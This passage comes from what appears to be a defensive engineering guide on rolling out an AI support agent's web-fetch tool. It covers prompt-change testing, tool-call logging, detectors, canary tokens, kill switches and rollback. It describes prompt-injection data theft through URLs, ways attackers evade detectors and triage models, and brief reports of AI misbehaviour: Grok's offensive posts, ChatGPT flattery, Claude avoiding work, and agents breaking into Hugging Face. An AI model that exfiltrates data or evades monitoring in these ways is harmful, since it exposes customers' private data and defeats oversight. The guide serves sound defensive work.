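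In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to other code, late on 7 July, had unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another possible cause, a change xAI made to the published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. No public test separates the effects of the two changes.

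If xAI's account is right, reviewing the prompt file alone would not have prevented the July incident, because the harmful text came from code elsewhere. Paixão and colleagues found the same problem when they traced changes in coding agents, where a one-line code edit can send the model a different prompt file without changing either prompt file. A team therefore has to check the complete text that the model receives.

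The same check can confirm that a prompt change has been reversed. InfoQ recounts one Reddit user's unverified claim that the length limits remained in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A team that stores a copy of each request could check such a claim in minutes.

### A procedure for prompt edits

The shop can release its new sentence in six steps:

1. **Version the text.** The team stores the system prompt, tool descriptions and schemas together, with the author and the reason for each edit. It also logs a hash of the fixed text in each assembled request, leaving out values such as the date.
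2. **Change one thing.** The new sentence goes out alone, without a new model or a reworded tool description.
3. **Ablate.** The team removes the new sentence, and then nearby lines one at a time, and runs the same tests on every model that will receive the prompt.
4. **Compare behaviour.** It replays the same requests under the old and new prompts and counts tool calls and questions as well as completed tasks.
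5. **Repeat the security tests.** The attacks from the test environment run again, because the edit may have changed how often they succeed.
6. **Release gradually.** The edit goes through a canary with a control group, as a new tool would.

The reason for a prompt change is easy to record when the change is made but hard to recover later. In four open-source coding agents, Paixão and colleagues found a direct explanation for only 48% of the text changes they traced. Without an explanation, a later developer can't tell whether a strange sentence is leftover clutter or was added in response to an incident.

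Removing one line at a time can miss the effect of lines that work together. If two sentences both ask for care with unknown links, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both changes a lot. A 20-line prompt has 190 pairs of lines, too many for most teams to test, so the shop should choose pairs that deal with the same tool or the same kind of risk.

For step 4, *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which the two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, asking a person or taking an action. This share reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. If 40 of 1,000 requests switch from asking to acting and another 40 switch the other way, the number of questions stays the same, but the share is 8%. Someone can then read those 80 cases.

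A model's outputs also vary from run to run, so the team needs to know how much difference to expect when nothing important has changed. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, used eight placebo edits, which altered only details such as the order of clauses. If a placebo edit changes the outcome of 3% of the shop's test requests and the new sentence changes 14%, most of the new sentence's effect comes from its meaning.

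Suppose the comparison gives these results:

| Per 100 sessions | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the employee | 22 | 9 |
| Calls to `look_up_order` | 62 | 71 |
| Calls to `read_staff_notes` | 18 | 34 |
| Calls to `fetch_url` | 6 | 15 |
| Completed tasks | 90 | 91 |

The edit did what the developer wanted, and task success alone would support releasing it. But at 200,000 sessions a week, the agent would open 30,000 web pages instead of 12,000. If one page in 100,000 contains an attack, the expected number of hostile pages rises from 0.12 to 0.30 a week, and the agent will more often have staff notes in its context when it opens one. The team could narrow the sentence to "check the order record before you ask" and run the comparison again.

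Small losses can also add up over many edits. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns of this drift and recommends running the full set of tests before every release. If ten edits each lower task success by half a percentage point, each could pass the shop's limit of three points, yet together they would lower it by five. The team should therefore compare every new prompt with the known-good version from some months earlier as well as with the current one. It should also add new test requests periodically so that the prompt doesn't become tuned to the old ones.

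## Monitoring tool calls for anomalies

The shop compared its two prompts by counting how often the agent called each tool. It can keep counting after a release to notice gradual changes in behaviour and to look for individual sessions in which an attacker may have hijacked the agent. These two tasks need different methods because a worse prompt or model shifts the average over thousands of sessions, while a theft can consist of one call that barely changes any average.

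### What to log for each call

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for enterprises has a minimum list of what to collect: who started the task and which agent carried it out, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. The company should also be able to match these records with its existing security logs. The shop adds two fields that are not on the list, the size of the arguments and the labels of the data that the agent has read so far in the session. One `fetch_url` call then produces this entry:

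| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the task | Employee 1184, summary of ticket 4127 |
| Agent version | One hash covering the model name, prompt, tool definitions and code |
| Tool | `fetch_url` 1.0.0 |
| Destination | First carrier's site, tracking page |
| Argument size | 74 characters |
| Data labels so far | U and P from `read_ticket`, P from `read_staff_notes` |
| Policy decision | Allowed by the carrier rule, no approval required |
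| Result | Page returned, no change to the shop's records |

If a version turns out to be faulty, the team can use its hash to find every session that ran on it. The labels show what the agent could have leaked at that moment, so an analyst doesn't have to work it out from the earlier entries.

The application should create a log entry for each tool call when the model requests it and complete the entry when the result arrives, so that refused or crashed calls are also recorded. The log should be stored on a server that the agent can't write to, because a hijacked agent could otherwise delete the record of its calls.

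A detailed log can become a second copy of the private data. In a theft through `fetch_url`, the web address contains the stolen notes, so a log of full addresses stores those notes again in a place where more people may read them. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of each decision, and to minimise or redact sensitive content. The shop can do this in four ways:

- It stores the ticket's number instead of its text.
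- It compares each outgoing address with the private text that the agent has read, and logs only the answer, such as "212 characters copied from staff notes".
- It replaces values that it has to match later, such as phone numbers, with a hash that also depends on a secret key. Without the key, anyone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match.
- It keeps the full text only for sessions that raised an alarm, in a separate encrypted store, and deletes it after 14 days.

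Deleting content makes attacks harder to find afterwards. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained one detector on tool names, response lengths and a coarse fingerprint of the arguments, and another on the text of the arguments and responses. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The first scored 0.64 and the second 0.92. The shop should run its content checks before deleting the content.

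### Fixed rules

An application can stop many data thefts with a simple rule about the order of tool calls. Once a session has read both untrusted content and private data, the application holds any call to a new destination until somebody approves it. It needs only two flags per session, which it sets as tool results arrive and checks before each outbound call. Ordinary code runs this check before the data leaves, so the rule can prevent a theft as well as report one.

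For the ticket agent, the rule is less selective than it looks because the first call in most sessions is `read_ticket`, which carries both labels and sets both flags at once. After that, the rule depends only on whether a destination is new. The carrier rule already refuses every site except three, so the shop should define a destination as a site plus a kind of page. The first carrier's tracking page is familiar, but its contact form is new, and an attacker might be able to collect data through a form.

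The shop can add a second rule based on whose data the agent has read. In the security tests, the hostile ticket came from one invented customer and asked for the notes on another, Ada Fenn. Few real summaries need a second customer's records, so the application can hold every `fetch_url` call in a session where the agent has read them. It holds the call rather than refusing it because some tickets do involve two customers, such as the sender and recipient of a gift. This rule doesn't catch an attacker who wants the notes on the customer whose ticket is open, but the check that an address appears word for word in the ticket covers that case.

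If too many calls are held, employees will approve them without reading them. Before switching a rule on, the team can apply it to the dry-run logs and count how many calls it would have held.

### Statistical baselines

Fixed rules catch only what somebody thought to forbid. A baseline describes what the agent normally does, and the team investigates departures from it:

| Measure | Where the baseline comes from | Example of a departure |
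|---|---|---|
| Calls to the older tools | Control group in the same week | Canary sessions read staff notes twice as often |
| Calls to `fetch_url` in one session | Dry run and staff stage | 45 calls |
| Length of the address | Dry run and staff stage | 900 characters, when the longest so far had 140 |
| Destination | List of pages seen so far | First request to a carrier's contact form |
| Order of calls | Control group and dry run | The agent reads staff notes again after opening a page |

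Address length and call rate work best when monitored together. If an attacker puts a 900-character staff note into one address, it exceeds the length limit. If the attacker splits the note into 20-character pieces, each address looks normal, but the theft takes 45 calls, which raises the call rate. A stolen phone number fits into one address of ordinary length, so neither measure detects it.

The team has to apply these limits to each session as well as to the group. At six `fetch_url` calls per 100 sessions, the canary's 10,000 weekly sessions produce about 600 calls. One session that makes 45 calls raises that total by 7.5%, which could pass for ordinary variation. A theft that takes only one call raises it by less than 0.2%.

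The control group has no `fetch_url`, so it can't supply a baseline for the new tool. On the first day, every destination is new and any address could be the longest so far. The baseline comes from the dry run and the staff stage instead. The dry run shows which addresses the agent requests in real sessions, although only the first request in each session is fully reliable. The 200 staff calls show how long the returned pages are and what the agent does after reading one, which the dry run can't show. A person approved each of those calls, so the baseline from them is less likely to include an attack.

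This first baseline contains only 200 calls. If address lengths keep following the same pattern, each new call has a 1 in 201 chance of having a longer address than all 200. That gives about three false alarms in a canary week and about 60 a week after full release, when the agent makes 12,000 calls a week. A kind of page that never appeared in the baseline could still account for up to 1.5% of normal use. The limits should therefore be provisional during the canary, and an unusual call should join the baseline only after somebody has explained it. If the system updated the limits automatically, an attacker could send slightly longer addresses each week until a long one looked normal.

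An unusual session often results from a mistake by the agent, not an attack. *TrajAD* (2026), which presents a detector that checks each step of a session, lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions as common anomalies. These are useful to find during a canary, but a team that treats them all as attacks will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Detectors that read whole sessions

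Learned detectors look at many features of a session at once, including combinations that nobody wrote a rule for. Two published systems show what they can do:

| | Zavrak | TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 605 sessions on 80 tasks, from eight models | 1,300 sessions for each of two agents, one for clinics and one for purchasing |
| Attacks or anomalies | 3,797 sessions with altered arguments, altered responses or both | 300 sessions for each agent, with tools in the wrong order or steps that don't fit together |
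| Detection rate | 92.7% | 96.3% for the clinic, 93.3% for purchasing |
| False alarms | 7.1% of normal sessions | About 3% and 7% |

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built from a record of normal sessions. The detector learns the usual order of tool calls and splits the sessions into short, stable sequences. A language model then summarises the conditions for each sequence, for example that a visit to orthopaedics follows a complaint about bones or joints. The detector flags a new session if it breaks either the order or the conditions. The figures in the table are for the version that uses DeepSeek-V3. The false-alarm rates are calculated from its published precision and accuracy, assuming a test with equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions. In an exercise at a technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 sessions in which testers had deliberately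 broken the usual order.

The order of calls would not reveal the attack on the shop, because a hostile ticket and an honest question about a late parcel can both lead the agent from `read_ticket` to `read_staff_notes` to `fetch_url`. In the attack, however, the notes belong to the wrong customer. TraceAegis might learn this as a condition, but the shop can check it with one line of code.

Research results conflict on how much the order of tool calls matters. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged the steps of each session into one set of numbers, which discards their order, and looked for outliers. This failed because one bad step disappeared in the average, and the F1 score was below 0.70 (F1 combines missed anomalies and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Yet Zavrak's best detector also ignored order, and it beat models that represented the links between calls. It had the advantage of learning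 from labelled attacks and keeping the most extreme value of each feature alongside the average. The attacks also mostly changed the content of calls rather than their sequence. A team should choose a detector for the attacks that its own tools allow. For `fetch_url`, the address matters more than its place in the session.

Zavrak's figures depend heavily on the test. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught 64.3% of attacks and raised false alarms on 27.4% of normal sessions. On the first dataset, a related model detected just 21 of 57 attacks that altered only the arguments. Theft through `fetch_url` is closest to these attacks, because the agent calls a permitted tool and only the address is wrong. The detector also reads only the first 512 characters of each argument and response, so an attacker could place stolen text after that point.

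Some of the weaker detectors had scored well on an easier test. When Zavrak split sessions randomly between training and testing, the detector that did not use content scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task. A team buying a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. This matters especially during a canary, when a new tool gives the agent new tasks.

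The shop could train its own detector on normal sessions from the control group and attacked sessions from the test environment. But every attacked session would contain invented customers, and the detector might learn to recognise their names instead of the attacks. Zavrak faced a similar problem, since all the attacks in the main dataset targeted one model while the normal sessions came from eight. The shop can reduce this risk by also running harmless tickets in the test environment and labelling them as normal.

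Zavrak's detector analyses a session after it has finished, which is too late to prevent a data theft but can still help the team find out how many customers an attack affected. TrajAD is meant to stop the agent before its next step, which can prevent a theft if it detects the first sign, such as a request for another customer's notes.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Both benchmarks in the table use fixed sets of sessions, so their attackers cannot adapt to the detector. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence that checks why an agent is calling a tool, warns that such tests can substantially overestimate robustness. Its own evaluation gives the attacker 200 attempts per case, with feedback about which calls the defence blocked.

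*SIEVE* (2025), another check on an agent's actions, had a more favourable result. An attacking model received the scoring policy, the decision threshold and a record of how the defence had handled the original attack, then rewrote the attack to make the harmful action look necessary for the user's task. The attack success rate rose only from 5.94% to 7.5%, which suggests that knowing the policy gives little advantage on the first try. But the attacker could rewrite each attack only once, and in the adaptive tests described earlier, most of the gain came from repeated revision. The result therefore doesn't show how often attacks would succeed after 200 tries.

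### Ten attacks in a million calls

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real (9.5 out of about 1,010). If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, investigating them all takes 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

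Detecting every attack would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms to a tenth instead would raise it to 8.7%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless call in 105,000.

The published detectors are far from that level. At a false-alarm rate of 7.1% per session, the shop's 200,000 weekly sessions would produce about 14,200 false alarms. If one session in 100,000 carries an attack, as in the earlier example, the shop would face about two attacks in the same week.

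Rules can shrink the problem before the detector sees it. Most tool calls cannot send anything out, so the company can leave them out of the search for data theft. It can then select the outbound calls that follow a suspicious sequence, and run the detector only on those. With invented but plausible numbers, a day looks like this:

| Step | Calls left | Malicious calls among them |
|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 1,000,000 | 10 |
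| Outbound calls | 40,000 | 10 |
| Outbound calls after the agent read another customer's records | 400 | 9 |
| Calls that the detector flags | About 28 | 8 or 9 |

The last row assumes that the detector flags 5% of the harmless calls it receives, 50 times the earlier rate, because calls that follow an odd sequence are more likely to look odd in other ways. Even so, almost a third of the alerts are real, and one person can investigate all 28 in less than five hours. This setup misses one theft, in which the attacker took only the notes on the ticket's own customer. The company also needs separate rules for attacks that change something without sending data out.

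A refused call can be an even better signal. Many refusals are harmless, such as when a customer uses a fourth carrier. But a refused address containing text from staff notes has almost no innocent explanation, and the team learns about the attack without losing any data.

Some companies will want a language model to sort the alerts instead of hiring 21 people. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a model on 46 real attacks in which the attacker controlled some of the alert's text, such as a file path or browser name. The model wrongly closed 19 of them as harmless. When an attacker used that text to try to persuade the model, it closed 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts, bringing the total to about 34 of the 46. Additional software around the model reduced the 56% to 30%. Most of the attempts led the model to call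 the case malicious, so a persistent attacker leaves a trail that the team can look for.

A model that sorts alerts reads private data and untrusted text, so the team should give it no outbound channel. It should decide which alerts people read first, but not be able to close any.

### Canary tokens in production

The fake records from the test environment can also protect the live system. The shop adds invented customers to its database, each with an order history, a staff note and an email address the team monitors. No real person will open a ticket in their names, so the agent has almost no reason to read their records. If one of their references appears in an outgoing request, or a message arrives at one of the email addresses, somebody has probably stolen data. The email addresses can expose a theft even when the data left through a channel the team had overlooked.

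Tokens of this kind are much better at detecting large thefts than small ones. Suppose the shop has 1,000,000 customer records, of which 1,000 are fake. If a thief copies *n* records chosen at random, the chance that at least one is fake is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Records stolen | Chance that at least one is fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

An attacker who wants the notes on one particular person will almost never touch a fake record. To cover this case, the application can add a new reference, such as SN-58213-HQ, to every private record just before the model reads it, then search all outgoing requests for these references. As in the security tests, the search can miss text that the agent has encoded or paraphrased, so finding no reference is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

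The shop has to exclude fake customers from sales reports and mailings. It should also list the scripts that read every record, such as the nightly backup, because they will otherwise trigger the alarm. Only a few people should know which customers are fake.

*AgentShield* (2026) sets a similar trap with fake tools that no real task requires. An agent that calls one has probably received hostile instructions. The evaluation used 48 attacks designed to evade detection, some by attackers who knew the names of the fake tools and some by attackers who knew the whole defence. Each attack was run three times in each of three languages on each of four models, for a total of 1,728 runs. No attack on a commercial model escaped detection.

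That result rests on fewer attacks than there were runs. GPT-5-mini refused every attack before it could do anything, so the detector was tested only on the 43 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini. It caught all of them, but with a sample that small, the true rate of evasion could still be as high as 7%. Even when the attack warned that a certain tool was a trap, agents still called the fake tools 87 times across all the models.

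In the shop's agent, a fake tool called `export_all_notes` might attract an attacker who asks for everything. It would help less against the late-parcel ticket, which names the real tools it needs. A fake tool also gives the model one more option to choose from, and the team should include it in the security tests and the canary like any other new tool.

### An audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

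Call patterns can also reveal a loss of quality when no attacker is involved. During the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, one heavy user had Claude analyse the logs of 6,852 sessions with 234,760 tool calls. The resulting report is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). InfoQ credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links her to the complaint on GitHub.

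The audit counted how many files Claude read for each edit it made. A programmer who edits a file without reading it, or the files that depend on it, is more likely to break something. The same is true of an agent:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
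| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Anyone with the logs can calculate the first two rows without judging whether the code was good. Both changed by a factor of three to five, and the user's interruptions rose at the same time. A team that had plotted reads per edit each week would have had a reason to investigate in February. Anthropic began investigating in early March.

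The audit is much less convincing about the cause. It attributes the problem to the model reasoning less, an estimate based partly on logs that lacked the reasoning text. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the complaint, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the application had stopped displaying the reasoning but the model was still doing it, and that the missing text had probably influenced the analysis.

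As InfoQ finds, the reported symptoms align closely with the three faults that Anthropic later confirmed, but the dates fit only loosely. Reads per edit had already fallen to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, before the first fault appeared on 4 March. The second fault began less than a week before the data ended, and the third came afterwards. Cherny mentioned an earlier change that fits the dates better, the release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February with a new default that let the model decide how long to think. But shortly before Cherny posted, the audit's author had written in the same thread that the problem persisted with this setting off and effort at its maximum.

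The user's work also changed during the same period. The user ran one to three sessions at once in February and five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects, with agents that started other agents. A session that begins with a finished plan may also need fewer reads, regardless of the model's quality. One commenter in the thread suggested that the agents had written so much code so quickly that it had become hard to work with.

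The good period is also a weak baseline. It contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with almost 15,000 from 8 to 23 March, and reads per edit were already falling, from 21.8 in the first week to 5.2 in the third. Most of the January logs were gone because Claude had deleted them, which is a good reason for the shop to keep its call counts for a year, even if it deletes the content after two weeks.

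Another figure from the audit shows how a new measure can mislead. The user had written a script to catch phrases Claude used when it tried to stop work early or avoid responsibility for a fault. The script fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that. But the user added each phrase only after an incident where Claude had used it, so the script would have found little in earlier sessions even if Claude had avoided work just as often using different phrases.

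All the sessions came from one person's four projects. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public collection of coding-agent logs, has a similar number of sessions (8,058) but from 52 users. Logs from many users make it easier to distinguish a change in the agent from a change in one person's work. A company that runs a canary can also compare reads per edit between the canary and control groups in the same week.

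## Stopping a release and undoing its effects

If a canary fails only on task success, the shop can return the affected employees to the old version and look for the cause later. A real theft is more urgent because the attacker may still be sending tickets. The team then has to close the route before it fully understands the attack:

1. Disable the tool. The shop's server refuses every call to `fetch_url`.
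2. Stop running sessions. The application ends every session that had the tool and cancels any work those sessions left in a queue.
3. Revoke credentials. The team cancels the sessions' access tokens, which are temporary keys for reading tickets, orders and staff notes.
4. Return to the known-good version, the configuration that the team has designated as stable.
5. Check whether data left, using the logs and canary tokens.
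6. Repair the records and memory that the agent changed.

Disabling the tool comes first because it can take seconds and leaves the rest of the agent working.

### Disabling the tool on the server

Removing `fetch_url` from the agent's tool list doesn't withdraw it from sessions that started earlier, because they still have the old list. If the shop offers the tool through MCP, an application can reuse its copy of the list until the list's suggested lifetime runs out. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) gives five minutes as an example. With that lifetime, an application that fetched the list at 11:35 could offer the tool to the model until 11:40, even if the shop removed it at 11:36.

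Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) lets the application keep using an expired tool list while it can't reach the server. Shutting down the server therefore blocks the tool but can leave it on the list. If the server instead stays up and answers each call to the tool with an error, that error can prompt the application to fetch the new list before the old one expires.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to disable tool access, or switch to read-only tools, when someone is abusing an agent's tools. Switching to read-only tools would fail here because `fetch_url` counts as read-only and is the agent's only outbound channel.

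### Stopping sessions and revoking access

OpenAI's enterprise guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may not cancel an access token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. For the ticket agent, each action alone leaves a gap:

| Action taken alone | What it stops | What can continue |
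|---|---|---|
| End the sessions | The model's next tool call | Anyone who has a session's access token can read records until it expires |
| Revoke the access tokens | Further reading of tickets, orders and notes | The agent can send out notes that it has already read, because `fetch_url` needs no credentials |

Okta, which manages logins for companies, describes a similar gap in its kill switch for agents. Once an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server, the agent can't get new tokens. Existing tokens still work until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them too. If the shop's tokens last an hour, one issued a minute before the shutdown works for another 59 minutes.

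An attacker can use stolen tokens without the application they came from. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that an attacker used compromised tokens from Drift, a sales application, to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft ran from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August. Stopping Drift's own sessions would probably not have ended it, because the attacker already had the tokens. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, Drift's owner announced on 20 August that it had revoked the connections to Salesforce, but by then the attacker had already copied the data.

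Asana, which makes project-management software, shut down its MCP server and reset every connection to it. UpGuard reports that Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 and took it offline on 4 June, after finding a bug that could show one organisation's data to another. Users had to reconnect by hand afterwards, according to SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), which prevented old connections from continuing after the fix. The bug had been live for almost five weeks, but there was no sign that anyone had exploited it.

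### Choosing a version to return to

AWS advises teams to roll back to a version they have explicitly designated as known-good, which may not be the previous version, since that one might be only an hour old. Suppose version 40 of the shop's agent ran for two months without trouble, version 41 added `fetch_url`, and version 42 corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt. Rolling back from 42 to 41 would restore the spelling mistake and keep the flaw that came with `fetch_url`, so the shop needs to return to 40.

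The known-good version has to include the model, prompt, tool definitions, code, permissions and network rules. If the shop restores only the prompt and tools, the carriers' sites stay on the egress allowlist, and another tool could still reach them.

Restoring an old version can also bring back weaknesses that a later version fixed. If version 41 limited `read_staff_notes` to the customer whose ticket is open, going back to version 40 lets the agent read any customer's notes again. The team should run new attacks against the known-good version too, and designate a newer version as known-good once it has proved stable. The team also needs to check that the old version still works with the current database and that the vendor still offers the model it uses.

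AWS sets a target of under five minutes for restoring an agent's earlier behaviour. It considers a slower process a sign of too many manual steps or of dependence on things the team hasn't prepared. It also recommends automating the process and rehearsing it every quarter.

Rollbacks at large companies can take much longer than five minutes. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. Fully restoring the earlier model took around 24 hours, partly because OpenAI had to keep the service stable.

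Google Cloud already had a switch for turning off the feature that caused its June 2025 outage, according to the incident report reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The new feature, which checked usage limits, had passed a region-by-region rollout because nothing had triggered its faulty code. Two weeks later, a policy change triggered that code, and programs crashed around the world. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but the switch, called the "red button", took about 25 minutes to prepare and 40 to reach every region. One large region needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because all the programs restarting at once overloaded a database.

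The shop runs a much smaller system, so it should be able to meet AWS's target. If it can't, the slow restore will inconvenience employees, but disabling `fetch_url` first will already have stopped the theft.

### Rehearsing the shutdown

A kill switch can itself cause an outage. Cloudflare (2025) describes one that began when its engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to a rule that runs other rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but other code then crashed when it tried to read the rule's missing result. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

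The change reached all of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. A kill switch has to be that fast, so a team can't release it gradually during an emergency and has to test it beforehand. The shop should rehearse using the kill switch on each kind of tool, first in the test environment. For `fetch_url`, the rehearsal should show whether the agent can still write a summary when the tool returns an error, or keeps calling the tool because the prompt says to use tools before asking the employee.

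### What rollback does not undo

Restoring version 40 changes what the agent will do next, but it leaves these effects in place:

| Effect | What remains | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data already sent | The attacker's copy | Replace any passwords in it and tell the people affected |
| Emails delivered | The message in the recipient's inbox | Send a correction |
| Records changed | A wrong refund or an altered order | Reverse each change, using the old value from the log |
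| Hostile text saved in memory or shared documents | Instructions that later sessions will read | Remove what the exposed sessions wrote, and look for copies |
| Sessions with the old tool list | A model that keeps requesting `fetch_url` | End the sessions and keep refusing the calls |

Restoring the whole database to its state before the attack would also erase the work employees have done since. Reversing changes one at a time avoids this, but only if the application logged the old values. The team should also copy the agent's memory before cleaning it, because the hostile text in it may show how the attack worked.

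Text that the agent saves can remain in place for a later release. Suppose the agent copies the attacker's instructions into a staff note before the shutdown. Version 40 has no outbound channel, so the note can distort a draft reply but can't make the agent send anything out. If the shop repairs `fetch_url` and releases it again a month later, the note or the original ticket can trigger another attack. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises blocking the malicious source so that the agent can't retrieve it again.

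### A timeline for fetch_url

The security tester in the earlier example found a redirect on one carrier's site that could carry data to an attacker. Suppose an attacker had found it before the tester did. The number of sessions exposed then depends on the size of the release and the time until shutdown, under these assumptions:

- The support department works 100 hours a week, with its 200,000 sessions spread evenly. That makes 2,000 sessions an hour in total and 100 in a 5% canary.
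- The first theft happens at 9:00 in both cases.
- The shop searches its outgoing requests for canary tokens every two hours and finds one at 11:00.
- The engineer on call needs 30 minutes to confirm the theft and six minutes to disable the tool.

| Time | Event | Sessions since 9:00, at 5% | Sessions since 9:00, at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent sends staff notes to the attacker | 0 | 0 |
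| 11:00 | The search finds a canary token | 200 | 4,000 |
| 11:30 | The engineer confirms the theft | 250 | 5,000 |
| 11:36 | The server refuses `fetch_url` | 260 | 5,200 |

An exposed session is one that could have used the tool, though most never called it. At six calls per 100 sessions, the team has about 16 outgoing requests to examine after the canary and 312 after a full release. The team can check these requests to see which notes were sent out. If an average session lasts three minutes, the team also has to end about five running sessions during the 5% canary, or 100 at full release.

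Google likewise assumes that detection and rollback take the same time with or without a canary. This is doubtful for data theft, because an attacker whose tickets go to employees at random reaches the canary only about once in 20 tries, so the first theft would probably come later. Suppose the attacker sends 20 tickets an hour, each asks for a different customer's notes, and every attack that reaches the tool works. By 11:36, the attacker would have stolen 52 customers' notes in a full release and two or three in the canary. But if one session can read every customer's notes, a single successful ticket could do as much damage in a 5% canary as in a full release.

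Most of the delay comes before the alert. If software disabled the tool one minute after the alert, the number of exposed sessions in the canary would fall from 260 to 202. Searching every 12 minutes instead, with the human response unchanged, would cut it to 80. AWS's five-minute target covers only the restore, so a team can meet it even if an attacker has had hours to act.

### Automatic and human triggers

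OpenAI recommends automating only containment measures that the company has approved in advance and whose effects are well bounded. People should decide material or ambiguous cases. Disabling `fetch_url` meets the conditions for automation because the agent can summarise tickets without it. At full release, the tool opens about 120 pages an hour. If employees need 30 seconds to open each page themselves, an hour of unnecessary shutdown adds one hour of work in total across the department.

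The shop could set its triggers as follows:

| Signal | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A canary token appears outside the system | Disable `fetch_url` immediately | Software |
| An allowed request contains a long passage from staff notes | Disable `fetch_url` immediately | Software |
| The control refuses a request that contains staff notes | End that session and investigate the ticket | Software, then a person |
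| One session calls `fetch_url` 45 times | Hold its next call | A person |
| Task success is significantly lower in the canary | Return the canary group to the old version | Software |
| The agent reads staff notes twice as often | Pause the rollout for review | A person |

Finding private data in an allowed request justifies shutting the tool down immediately, even if some alarms are false, because the data may already have reached an attacker. A refused request leaks nothing, and if every refusal disabled the tool, anyone whose hostile ticket tricked the model could turn the tool off for all employees.

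An automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a tool that people depend on. If an agent reorders medicine for a hospital, a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could delay a delivery. The hospital might instead have the software require approval for each order while a person investigates the alarm.

Human review can also leave a dangerous process running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert in June to agents moving through the company's network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The shop can reduce this risk with a deadline. If nobody has explained a suspicious session within 30 minutes, the software disables the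 tool until somebody does.

### Changing the manifest and the tests

The manifest said that `fetch_url` could reach only three carriers' sites, and the redirect proved this wrong. The person who accepted the nine data-theft paths relied on that limit, so all nine acceptances lapse. The repaired tool gets a new version number, new hashes and a corrected entry:

```yaml
tool: fetch_url
version: 1.1.0
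sends_to: three carriers' sites; code refuses redirects to any other site
approved_for: []
```

The team should also check every other tool that follows web links for the same fault. If version 40 had contained the weakness, the shop would also have to withdraw that version's known-good status.

The team turns the attacker's ticket into a permanent security test, replacing the real customers with invented ones. They add variations on the ticket's wording and test the control directly with a redirect from each carrier's site. In another test, they send a canary token by the same route and measure how long the alarm takes, because a two-hour delay would now count as a fault. To test the cleanup procedure, they put the attacker's text into a staff note and check that the procedure finds it.

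OpenAI recommends drills that include a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It also tells companies to document the conditions for an agent to resume work. For the shop, that means passing the new tests, finding no hostile text left in memory or notes, and getting a new decision on each of the nine paths. `fetch_url` 1.1.0 then starts again with a dry run.
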